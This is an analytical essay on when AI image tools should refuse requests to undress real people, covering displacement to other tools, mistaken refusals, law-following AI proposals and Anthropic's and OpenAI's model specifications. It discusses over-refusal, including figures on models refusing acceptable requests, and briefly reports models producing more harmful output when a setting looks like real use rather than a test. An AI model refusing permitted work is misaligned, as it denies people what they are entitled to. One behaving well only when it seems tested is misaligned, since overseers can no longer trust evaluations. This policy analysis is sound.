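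The results fit displacement, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that AI images were spreading everywhere in 2025 and ordinary pornography was not. On the first site the rise began in March, before either event, perhaps because of British enforcement deadlines. The 4chan result is statistically weak because the study compared it with only nine other boards. The study also concerns the closing of a place to share images, and people may respond differently to losing a tool for making them.

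### How displacement changes the calculation

Let d be displacement, here the share of refused users without consent who get the same image from another tool. Refusing one of their requests then prevents an average harm of only (1 − d)H instead of H. But honest users can go elsewhere too. If a share e of them do, a refusal costs them (1 − e)B instead of B. With p still the probability that consent is missing, a provider should refuse when

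p(1 − d)H > (1 − p)(1 − e)B.

If honest and dishonest users are equally likely to find another tool, the two factors cancel and the threshold is the same as before. When everyone can easily use another site, refusing also does little harm to honest users. The objection that refusal is pointless because users will go elsewhere therefore works only if dishonest users are more likely to do so. They may be, since a man who wants to humiliate his former girlfriend can upload her photograph to a disreputable website at no risk to himself, while a woman might hesitate to upload her own.

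The case for refusal is weakest when no honest user goes elsewhere (e = 0). The provider should then refuse when p > B/(B + (1 − d)H).

| Displacement of dishonest users | Refuse above this p if H = 10B | Refuse above this p if H = 50B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 50% | 16.7% |
| 99% | 91% | 67% |

If 80% of requests lack consent and the harm is fifty times the benefit, refusal is the better policy until displacement passes 99.5%. If only 10% lack consent, refusal stops being the better policy at 82%. Displacement therefore matters most for providers whose users are mostly honest, and they also have the most to gain from checking consent.

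The formula assumes that the substitute does as much harm as the original, which is doubtful in Grok's case. Grok posted its pictures in a public thread, often under the victim's post. A nudification site gives the user a private file that they may never share, but the file may show full nudity where Grok would have stopped at a bikini. If the substitute does harm H′, refusal prevents H − dH′. When half the dishonest users go elsewhere, refusal increases the total harm only if the substitute is more than twice as harmful as the original.

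A provider's displacement also depends on what its competitors do. When most apps will make these images, almost any refused user can find one that will, so each company can truthfully say that its own refusal achieves little. If they all acted on that reasoning, displacement would stay high for all of them. An app store or legislature that makes many tools refuse at once can prevent more than the sum of what each company could prevent by refusing alone.

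There is some reason to think that displacement falls well short of 100%. Nudification sites had millions of visits before the craze on X. If everyone who wanted such pictures had already been using those sites, Grok would have attracted few new users. But its output grew fourteenfold once users could undress someone with a single reply, and it fell sharply when X began to charge. Many of those users were probably following a fashion and wouldn't have searched for a specialised website, paid for it and uploaded a photograph. Of the face-swap apps that completed every swap, 56% required a purchase, at an average price of about five dollars, which won't stop a determined abuser but may deter a bored teenager.

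The fashion might also have faded without any restriction, and X had no comparison group. Better evidence would come from a provider that introduced a block in different countries at randomly chosen times, while researchers tracked local visits to nudification sites. xAI limited Grok's image tools in Minnesota in the late summer, but this is a flawed version of that experiment because the state's law also applied to nudification sites. Any change in their traffic could have come from either restriction.

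### Refusing harmless requests

Software blocks some harmless requests because it misapplies a rule, and others because the rule forbids them. A filter that classifies a photograph of a breast examination as pornography is misapplying a ban on sexual imagery, and better software could correct the error. If a provider that refuses all sexual images of real people rejects a performer's request for a nude of herself, the software has worked as intended, and only a change to the rule would allow the image.

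Whether a refusal counts as an error sometimes depends on how the company defines "sexual". A surgeon's simulation of a reconstructed chest breaks a rule against all nudity, so refusing it is a drawback of the rule rather than an error. The same refusal would be an error under a rule that bans only sexual acts and poses. A company can therefore lower its apparent error rate by writing a broader rule, even though the surgeon still can't get the image.

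Data from Fontana and colleagues give an unintended estimate of how often such errors might occur. Their model flagged 2,643 conversations, and the human reviewer rejected the flag on 1,117 of them. If X had used the model as a filter, 42% of its refusals would have been mistakes by the reviewer's standard. That share is high even though the model wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of the harmless conversations, because harmless conversations, at about 48,000, far outnumbered harmful ones.

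The 42% isn't a reliable estimate for another company's product. The researchers wanted a sensitive detector because a person would check the results. Their sample also contained only requests that Grok had fulfilled, so the most obvious abuse may already have been missing. When three of the researchers labelled the same 200 conversations, they sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or whether it showed a real person. Better software can't remove errors in such cases, because there is no agreed answer to train it on.

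Even so, the figures suggest that a filter can make many mistakes and still be worth having. Suppose the user's loss from each wrongly refused edit equals the value of a lawful sexual image. The 1,117 mistakes would then outweigh the 1,526 correct refusals only if each correct refusal prevented harm equal to less than about three-quarters of that loss. Most of the mistakes probably cause a much smaller loss, since the user can change the request or open another app.

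Mistaken refusals affect some people more than others, however. Many platforms' rules count a woman's bare chest as nudity but not a man's, and a filter trained to enforce them will treat two similar photographs differently. This is a problem for a woman who wants to retouch a picture of herself breastfeeding, and the rules are unclear for people whose bodies don't fit either category, like the couple whose photographs Meta removed before one partner's chest surgery. Artists who work from life have a related problem, because a filter that measures exposed skin cannot tell a figure study from pornography. These people get the same refusal each time they use the tool, while most users never see it.

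The same bias may also explain the uneven results in the face-swap audit. A filter that reacts most readily to light-skinned women protects them best from abuse, but is probably also the most likely to refuse their legitimate pictures. A dark-skinned man would have fewer wrongful refusals but less protection. Making the filter equally sensitive for everyone would protect him better, but it would also wrongly refuse more of his pictures.

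Safety tests give companies little reason to reduce wrongful refusals. Daffalla and colleagues counted an app as safe if it refused all four nude swaps, so an app that also refused every beach photograph could have earned the same grade. OpenAI's published tests leave out wrongful refusals too. A fairer audit would use matched pictures of men and women with different skin tones, in the same poses and clothes, along with surgical photographs, breastfeeding and works of art. It would report wrongful refusals for each group as well as the harmful images that got through.

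Such an audit could measure errors but not how much users lose because of the rule, since no user wanted the test pictures. To measure that loss, a provider would have to learn who its refused users are. It could invite them to appeal and count how many show that they are the person in the photograph. It would learn more from a trial that let verified adults make images of themselves, which would show how many people wanted such pictures enough to go through the check.

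## Should a law-following AI refuse what the law allows?

A trial with verified adults would show a provider how many lawful requests its refusals block, but not whether an AI built to obey the law should block any of them. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two other legal scholars propose AI agents that stay loyal to the people who direct them but refuse to do anything illegal on their behalf. The scholars worry mostly about agents that refuse too little, and say much less about acts that are legal or might be.

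### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, which an image model cannot. They focus on agents because agents can break the law in many more ways than software that only generates content. Their reasoning still applies to an image model when making the picture is itself illegal, as it can be in England. It applies even more directly to a system like Grok, which posted the pictures it made.

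"Law-Following AI: Designing AI Agents to Obey Human Laws" contrasts a law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its user and the risk seems worth taking. Asked to undress a colleague in a photograph, a henchman would refuse only if the user were likely to get into trouble. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal request even if nobody could find out.

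The agent's duties would be about as broad as a person's. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, and they doubt that an agent should have to obey every law. The agent would become a "legal actor", meaning that it would have legal duties but no rights, and the law would attribute actions to it. They write that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Developers and users would have a separate duty to ensure that their agents follow the law. Otherwise, a company could escape a legal duty by replacing an employee with software that has none.

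More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that some thought calling the AI a legal actor would draw attention away from its developer. Others thought nobody could fairly judge whether an agent had broken the law without giving it some rights, such as the right to a lawyer or an appeal.

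Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers the legal side easier than ensuring that a model keeps obeying the law. Spanish law already allows lawsuits and fines against investment funds and communities of property owners, although they are not legal persons. But a model may behave well only when the setting looks like a test. In one experiment that Hernandez Delgado cites, five of 25 language models were more likely to produce harmful output when the setting suggested real use.

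### What an AI can believe

Most crimes require a mental state, such as intent or knowledge, and English law on intimate images depends partly on what the accused believed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that many of these states are largely functional. On this view, an intention is mostly a plan or disposition to bring something about, and software could have one without feeling anything.

Courts can't read human minds either, so they infer intent from outward evidence. For an AI, that evidence might include the user's instructions, the information supplied for the task, and the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. This reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, so innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence of innocent intent. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest dropping the mental element for AI agents. An agent would then break the rule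 if it did the forbidden thing when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm.

Suppose a user writes that the woman in the photograph agreed. If an AI knows whatever somebody enters into it, the model knows that the user made this claim but not that it is true. That seems right, but under this test, the less information a company gives its model, the harder it is to show that the model broke a rule about knowledge. A requirement of reasonable belief avoids this problem, because a model with too little information would lack grounds for believing that the woman agreed.

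The version without a mental element works badly for a system that makes the same decision over and over. If one claim of consent in ten is false, a reasonable person still wouldn't expect any particular claim to be false. A person who trusts a friend's word takes this kind of risk a few times in a lifetime, but a model could grant 100,000 such requests and make 10,000 non-consensual images without ever breaking the rule.

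One proposal from the workshop discussions is instead to consider an AI's behavior unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same kind of thing. That standard might suit driving, where most people are fairly careful, but it suits nudification much less because so many of the people doing it are abusive. If 80% of all nude images made from clothed photographs lacked consent, a system could meet the standard even if 75% of the ones it made lacked consent.

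### Unclear law and unclear facts

An agent also has to decide what to do when it isn't sure whether an act is legal. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it rely on its own reading of the law, but worry that it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict what a court would decide, as American federal judges do when they apply unsettled state law. The prediction would have to leave out improper influences, such as the chance of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence, and would be hard to make for questions that never reach a court. Even with a good method, they don't think an agent must always avoid acts it predicts may be unlawful, since nobody expects perfect compliance from people.

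All of this concerns what the law means. In the request for a nude picture, the law may be clear and the facts missing. An English court could hear from the woman and decide whether she consented. The agent can predict that a court would convict if she hadn't and acquit if she had, but it still doesn't know whether she consented.

Existing models are much better at refusing requests that are illegal on their face. Hernandez Delgado describes a test in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating the laws of war, for example by targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of them. The request "Make a nude version, she agreed" contains no such obvious sign of illegality.

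### Compliance, safety margin or company policy

A refusal can relate to the law in three ways. It is compliance when the law requires grounds for acting that the AI doesn't have. It is a safety margin when the act may be lawful, the AI can't tell, and its designers have decided how much risk to accept. It is company policy when the act is plainly lawful and the company declines anyway. The same refusal to the user with the photograph can be any of these, depending on where the user is and what the system would do with the picture.

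Suppose a user in England hires a human retoucher, instead of using a model, to make a sexual image of a woman. The retoucher has only her photograph and a stranger's word that she agreed. If she didn't, he has no good grounds for claiming that he reasonably believed she had. A law-abiding retoucher would therefore refuse, and an AI with the same duties would have to do the same, so by refusing it obeys the law. The line between obeying the law and going beyond it is a little blurred, because the retoucher commits no offence if the woman did agree. But then only luck has kept him within the law, and he could have protected himself by getting adequate grounds first.

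US federal law leads to a different answer, because a user who only keeps the picture doesn't break the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A provider that refuses to make this picture of a clearly adult woman is therefore applying its own policy. If the system would also post the picture, as Grok did, it might be distributing a non-consensual image, so refusing is a safety margin. If the user admits that she objected and still wants the system to post it, refusing is compliance with the law. If her age is in doubt, refusing is a safety margin even when the picture would stay private.

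Compliance with the EU's ban depends on the provider's safeguards as a whole, so no rule in the AI Act requires the model to refuse this particular user. But to meet its own obligation, the provider may have to refuse everyone who makes the same claim. Refusing this user is a safety margin that forms part of the company's compliance with the law.

| What the AI would do | With only the user's word | With properly checked consent |
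|---|---|---|
| England: make a private image | Compliance | Company policy |
| US federal law: make a private image | Company policy | Company policy |
| US federal law: make the image and post it | Safety margin | Company policy |
| EU: make an image | Safety margin, and part of the provider's compliance | Company policy |
| Minnesota, if its ban takes effect again | Compliance | Compliance |

The distinction affects what a company should tell the people it refuses. It would misinform an American user who asks for a private picture by calling the request illegal under federal law. The distinction also affects where a refused user should complain. Someone in Minnesota with the woman's signed consent would need the legislature or a court to change the law. A couple refused because of a safety margin need the provider to offer a better check, and a performer whose consent the provider has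 already verified can fairly ask it to defend its policy.

### The case for stopping where the law stops

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer aligning AI to law over aligning it to values that developers choose, mainly because law has more legitimacy. They give the example of Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced racially diverse "1943 German soldiers" and refused to make pictures of white couples but made pictures of couples of other races. Many people thought the results reflected the values of a small group of employees. Statutes, by contrast, come from elected legislatures, and courts can strike them down or settle disagreements about what they require.

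A safety margin gives some of this authority back to the company. Elected representatives decided which acts to forbid, and the company also forbids similar acts that the law allows. It decides how wide to make the margin, and a user who is refused can't ask a court to narrow it.

The workshop discussions also raised the concern that software could enforce laws too strictly. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and scholars have warned that automated monitoring could apply European privacy law more aggressively than legislators intended. An AI with a safety margin goes beyond perfect enforcement because it also blocks lawful conduct. In OpenAI's tests, its early 2025 model GPT-4.5 refused 15% to 29% of acceptable requests, according to figures that O'Keefe and colleagues cite.

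Adjusting the margin for each user can also lead to discrimination. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues describe a model that learns that men commit more violent crime and then refuses men requests it would grant to women. The same could happen with nude pictures. Under the threshold formula, the model should even treat men more strictly if their claims of consent were false more often, since the formula treats every distinguishable group separately. A uniform margin avoids this problem, but the model then refuses more honest women.

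O'Keefe and colleagues think their case for law-following AI is strongest for AI that exercises government power, and they are unsure when the law should require it elsewhere. They also say that law need not be the only constraint on an AI. Their argument from legitimacy is a good reason to prefer public law when it conflicts with a company's values, but it is a weaker objection to a company that obeys the law and also declines some lawful work, as many human professionals do.

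### The case for going further

Legislators usually write for people who know their own circumstances. A man who photographs his partner is in the room with her, so he knows whether she has agreed or is upset, and the law can leave him free to act on that knowledge. An image model given the same freedom lacks the information that made it safe, and uses that freedom for millions of strangers. This argument is weaker for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because Congress wrote it with AI-made images in mind and still did not ban creating them privately. It is stronger for older laws, whose drafters never considered a machine that would make a nude image of anyone on request.

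The law also tolerates some risk beforehand because it can punish people afterwards. Fear of prison, a lawsuit or public disgrace deters many people, but an AI that simply does what its user wants has no such fear by default. Its developer can be sued, though insurance may weaken this deterrent. The workshop proceedings note that insurers seem to have done little to improve security practices in the comparable field of cybersecurity. Other participants were more hopeful that rules like those on employers' liability could give private companies adequate incentives.

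Neither view helps much when the woman never learns that the picture exists. Nobody will sue over it, so legal remedies can't make up for the model not refusing the request.

An AI that refuses only what a statute prohibits can also defeat the statute's purpose. Hernandez Delgado warns that a system trained on the letter of the law may look for the closest thing the wording allows. Under US federal law, a model could make the nude picture, decline to post it, and give it to a user who has said he will post it, which would leave the woman no better off.

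The obvious remedy is to train the AI on the spirit of the law, which requires it to work out what each law is for. Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the moral judgments that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. A written safety margin partly avoids this problem. People decide in advance what the law is meant to protect and how much caution that requires, and the model only applies their decision. The company still makes a moral choice, but users and legislators can see it and object.

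### When a safety margin is justified

The threshold formula for sexual images also works for other requests, with p as the chance that the user's claim of permission is false and H and B still the harm and benefit. For a modest p, refusal is better only if the harm is much larger than the benefit. To justify refusal, the harm should also be lasting, because the ordinary legal process is usually enough when a court or a payment can remedy the harm later.

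The AI must also be unable to check the decisive fact at a reasonable cost. Suppose a perfect check costs c for each request. Checking everyone then gives an average gain of (1 − p)B − c, while refusing everyone gives zero, so refusal is better only if

c > (1 − p)B.

If 80% of claims are false, a check is worth having as long as its burden is less than a fifth of the benefit of a lawful use. For nude images, that burden has to include the intrusion and the risk of a leak as well as the money.

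The margin should block few lawful uses. This needs to be a separate condition because, with a large enough H, the formula would justify a margin that blocked almost everything. Such a margin might prevent more harm than it caused, but a company would then be governing a large area that the legislature had left free. Refusal can also do serious harm. The workshop proceedings give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and leaves allied soldiers exposed.

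The rule's trigger should be easy to recognise, or the AI will also refuse requests that nobody meant the rule to cover. Suppose that one request in a thousand asks for a sexual image of a real person, and that the person has not consented in 80% of these cases. Suppose also that a lawful image brings one unit of benefit and a non-consensual one does fifty units of harm. In a million requests, refusing all 1,000 of these gives a net gain of 39,800 units. If the filter also blocks 4% of the other 999,000 requests, each worth one unit, the whole gain disappears. This is a realistic worry, since the detector in the study of Grok's public replies wrongly flagged about 2.3% of harmless conversations.

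Finally, people who can prove what the AI can't find out by itself should be able to get an exception. The margin exists because the AI lacks a fact. Once a user reliably supplies that fact, continuing to refuse is company policy and needs a different defence.

Hernandez Delgado proposes a legal benchmark that would measure how often a model accepts unlawful requests and how often it refuses lawful ones, including under pressure over many turns. If a model deliberately refuses some lawful requests as a safety margin, the benchmark would have to count those refusals separately from mistaken ones. Otherwise, a company could excuse an inaccurate filter as caution, or get a bad score for justified caution.

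### A licensed photograph and a locked account

Two requests unrelated to sex show how the conditions work. In the first, a user asks an agent to copy a professional photograph into a brochure and says the business has a licence. In the second, a user asks an agent to break into an email account and says that the account is their own and they have lost the password. Both acts are generally illegal without permission, and the agent has only the user's word that permission exists.

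| Condition | Copying the photograph | Breaking into the account |
|---|---|---|
| Grave and lasting harm | Usually lost income, which a later payment can replace | Exposed messages, theft or stalking |
| Decisive fact that the agent can't check | Often checkable from a licence or an invoice | The agent can't check, but the email company may be able to |
| Few lawful uses lost | No, licensed copying is routine | Yes, most owners can use account recovery |
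| Trigger easy to recognise | No, an image rarely shows who owns it | Yes, the agent would be getting round a login |
| Route to exceptions | Proof of the licence | Account recovery, or written authority for a security test |

The photograph case doesn't justify a margin. If unlicensed copying harms the photographer as much as licensed copying benefits the business, the agent should refuse only when more than half of users' claims to have a licence are false. Even if one claim in five were false, refusal would be justified only if the harm were more than four times the benefit. Demanding paperwork for every picture would obstruct much ordinary office work, and photographers can often find published copies and send a bill. A harder case is a user who wants to publish an unreleased film that has obviously leaked. The harm would be larger and much less reversible, so the agent should ask for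 more than a one-sentence assurance.

The email account is the opposite case. Suppose that one claim of ownership in twenty is false, and that breaking into a stranger's account does fifty times as much harm as getting into one's own does good. The agent should then refuse if the chance of a false claim is above about 2%. Here it is 5%, so the agent should refuse even though 95% of the users are honest. It can still help them by guiding them through the email company's recovery process. If nine in ten honest users get back in this way, a refusal harms them only a tenth as much on average, and the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

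Account recovery doesn't help everyone. A woman may need her late father's messages to settle his affairs, or a small firm may have lost the only employee who knew the password. These users have real grievances, but the email company is far better placed to examine a death certificate or a company record than an agent that sees only a typed explanation.

The nude image case is like the account case in that the harm is similar in size and the agent cannot check the decisive fact. But no institution already has a record of whether the woman consents, the way an email company has the details of an account. A provider that wanted an equally good way to allow exceptions would have to build one.

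### Rules and judgment at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a long document about their character and values, *Claude's Constitution*. It wrote the document for its general-access models and calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. In the accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the company concedes that fixed rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". It keeps a few such rules, called hard constraints, for conduct with especially high stakes. For everything else it prefers judgment, because a rule can produce bad results in a situation that nobody anticipated.

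The January 2026 version compares Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom Anthropic says people trust to use judgment rather than a rigid checklist. The comparison works best when the model has the kind of evidence a professional would have. A senior surgeon wouldn't operate on a competent adult because her husband said over the phone that she had agreed. An experienced surgeon would know to ask her, but couldn't work out her answer from experience. Anthropic's reasons for having some fixed rules therefore apply fairly well to decisions about an absent person's consent, whether or not a company makes those rules absolute.

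OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) still reads the document as a set of rules for action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. He thinks this contrast has grown, if anything.

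The Spec's rule on legality has changed. In 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a model was not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that this went further than US law, which generally protects explaining how to do something illegal. The February 2025 wording that O'Keefe and colleagues quote concerns illegal activity by the model itself, including the production of illegal content. If a user requests a private nude, a rule against facilitating crime makes the user's plans for the picture relevant, whereas a rule against only producing illegal content gives no reason to refuse under US federal law unless the picture is itself unlawful, for example because the person shown is a child.

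In the 2026 version, OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of its highest-ranking rules puts more emphasis on preventing violations of law and exposure of private information. Mowshowitz thinks this change is for the worse because it gives less prominence to preventing physical harm. OpenAI also asks models in the new text to follow the letter and spirit of their instructions, and not to get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task. So a model that refuses to undress someone in a photograph shouldn't then pass the job to another tool.

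OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, since it would be "substituting its own judgment" for theirs. This is sound advice about a user's own wishes, such as whether to send an angry email, but it offers little guidance when the user wants a picture and the person who might object is absent. Another of the Spec's values, care, is more relevant because it includes attention to the circumstances of people affected by the model's work. But even an attentive model may not know whether the woman in the photograph agreed to the picture.

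The two approaches differ most over who may make an exception. If OpenAI wrote a safety margin into its highest-ranking rules, the model would apply it and leave any exceptions to the company. A patient with a surgeon's letter would get the same refusal as everyone else until the company changed the rule. A model that relied on its own judgment could help that patient at once, but a forged letter could also fool it.
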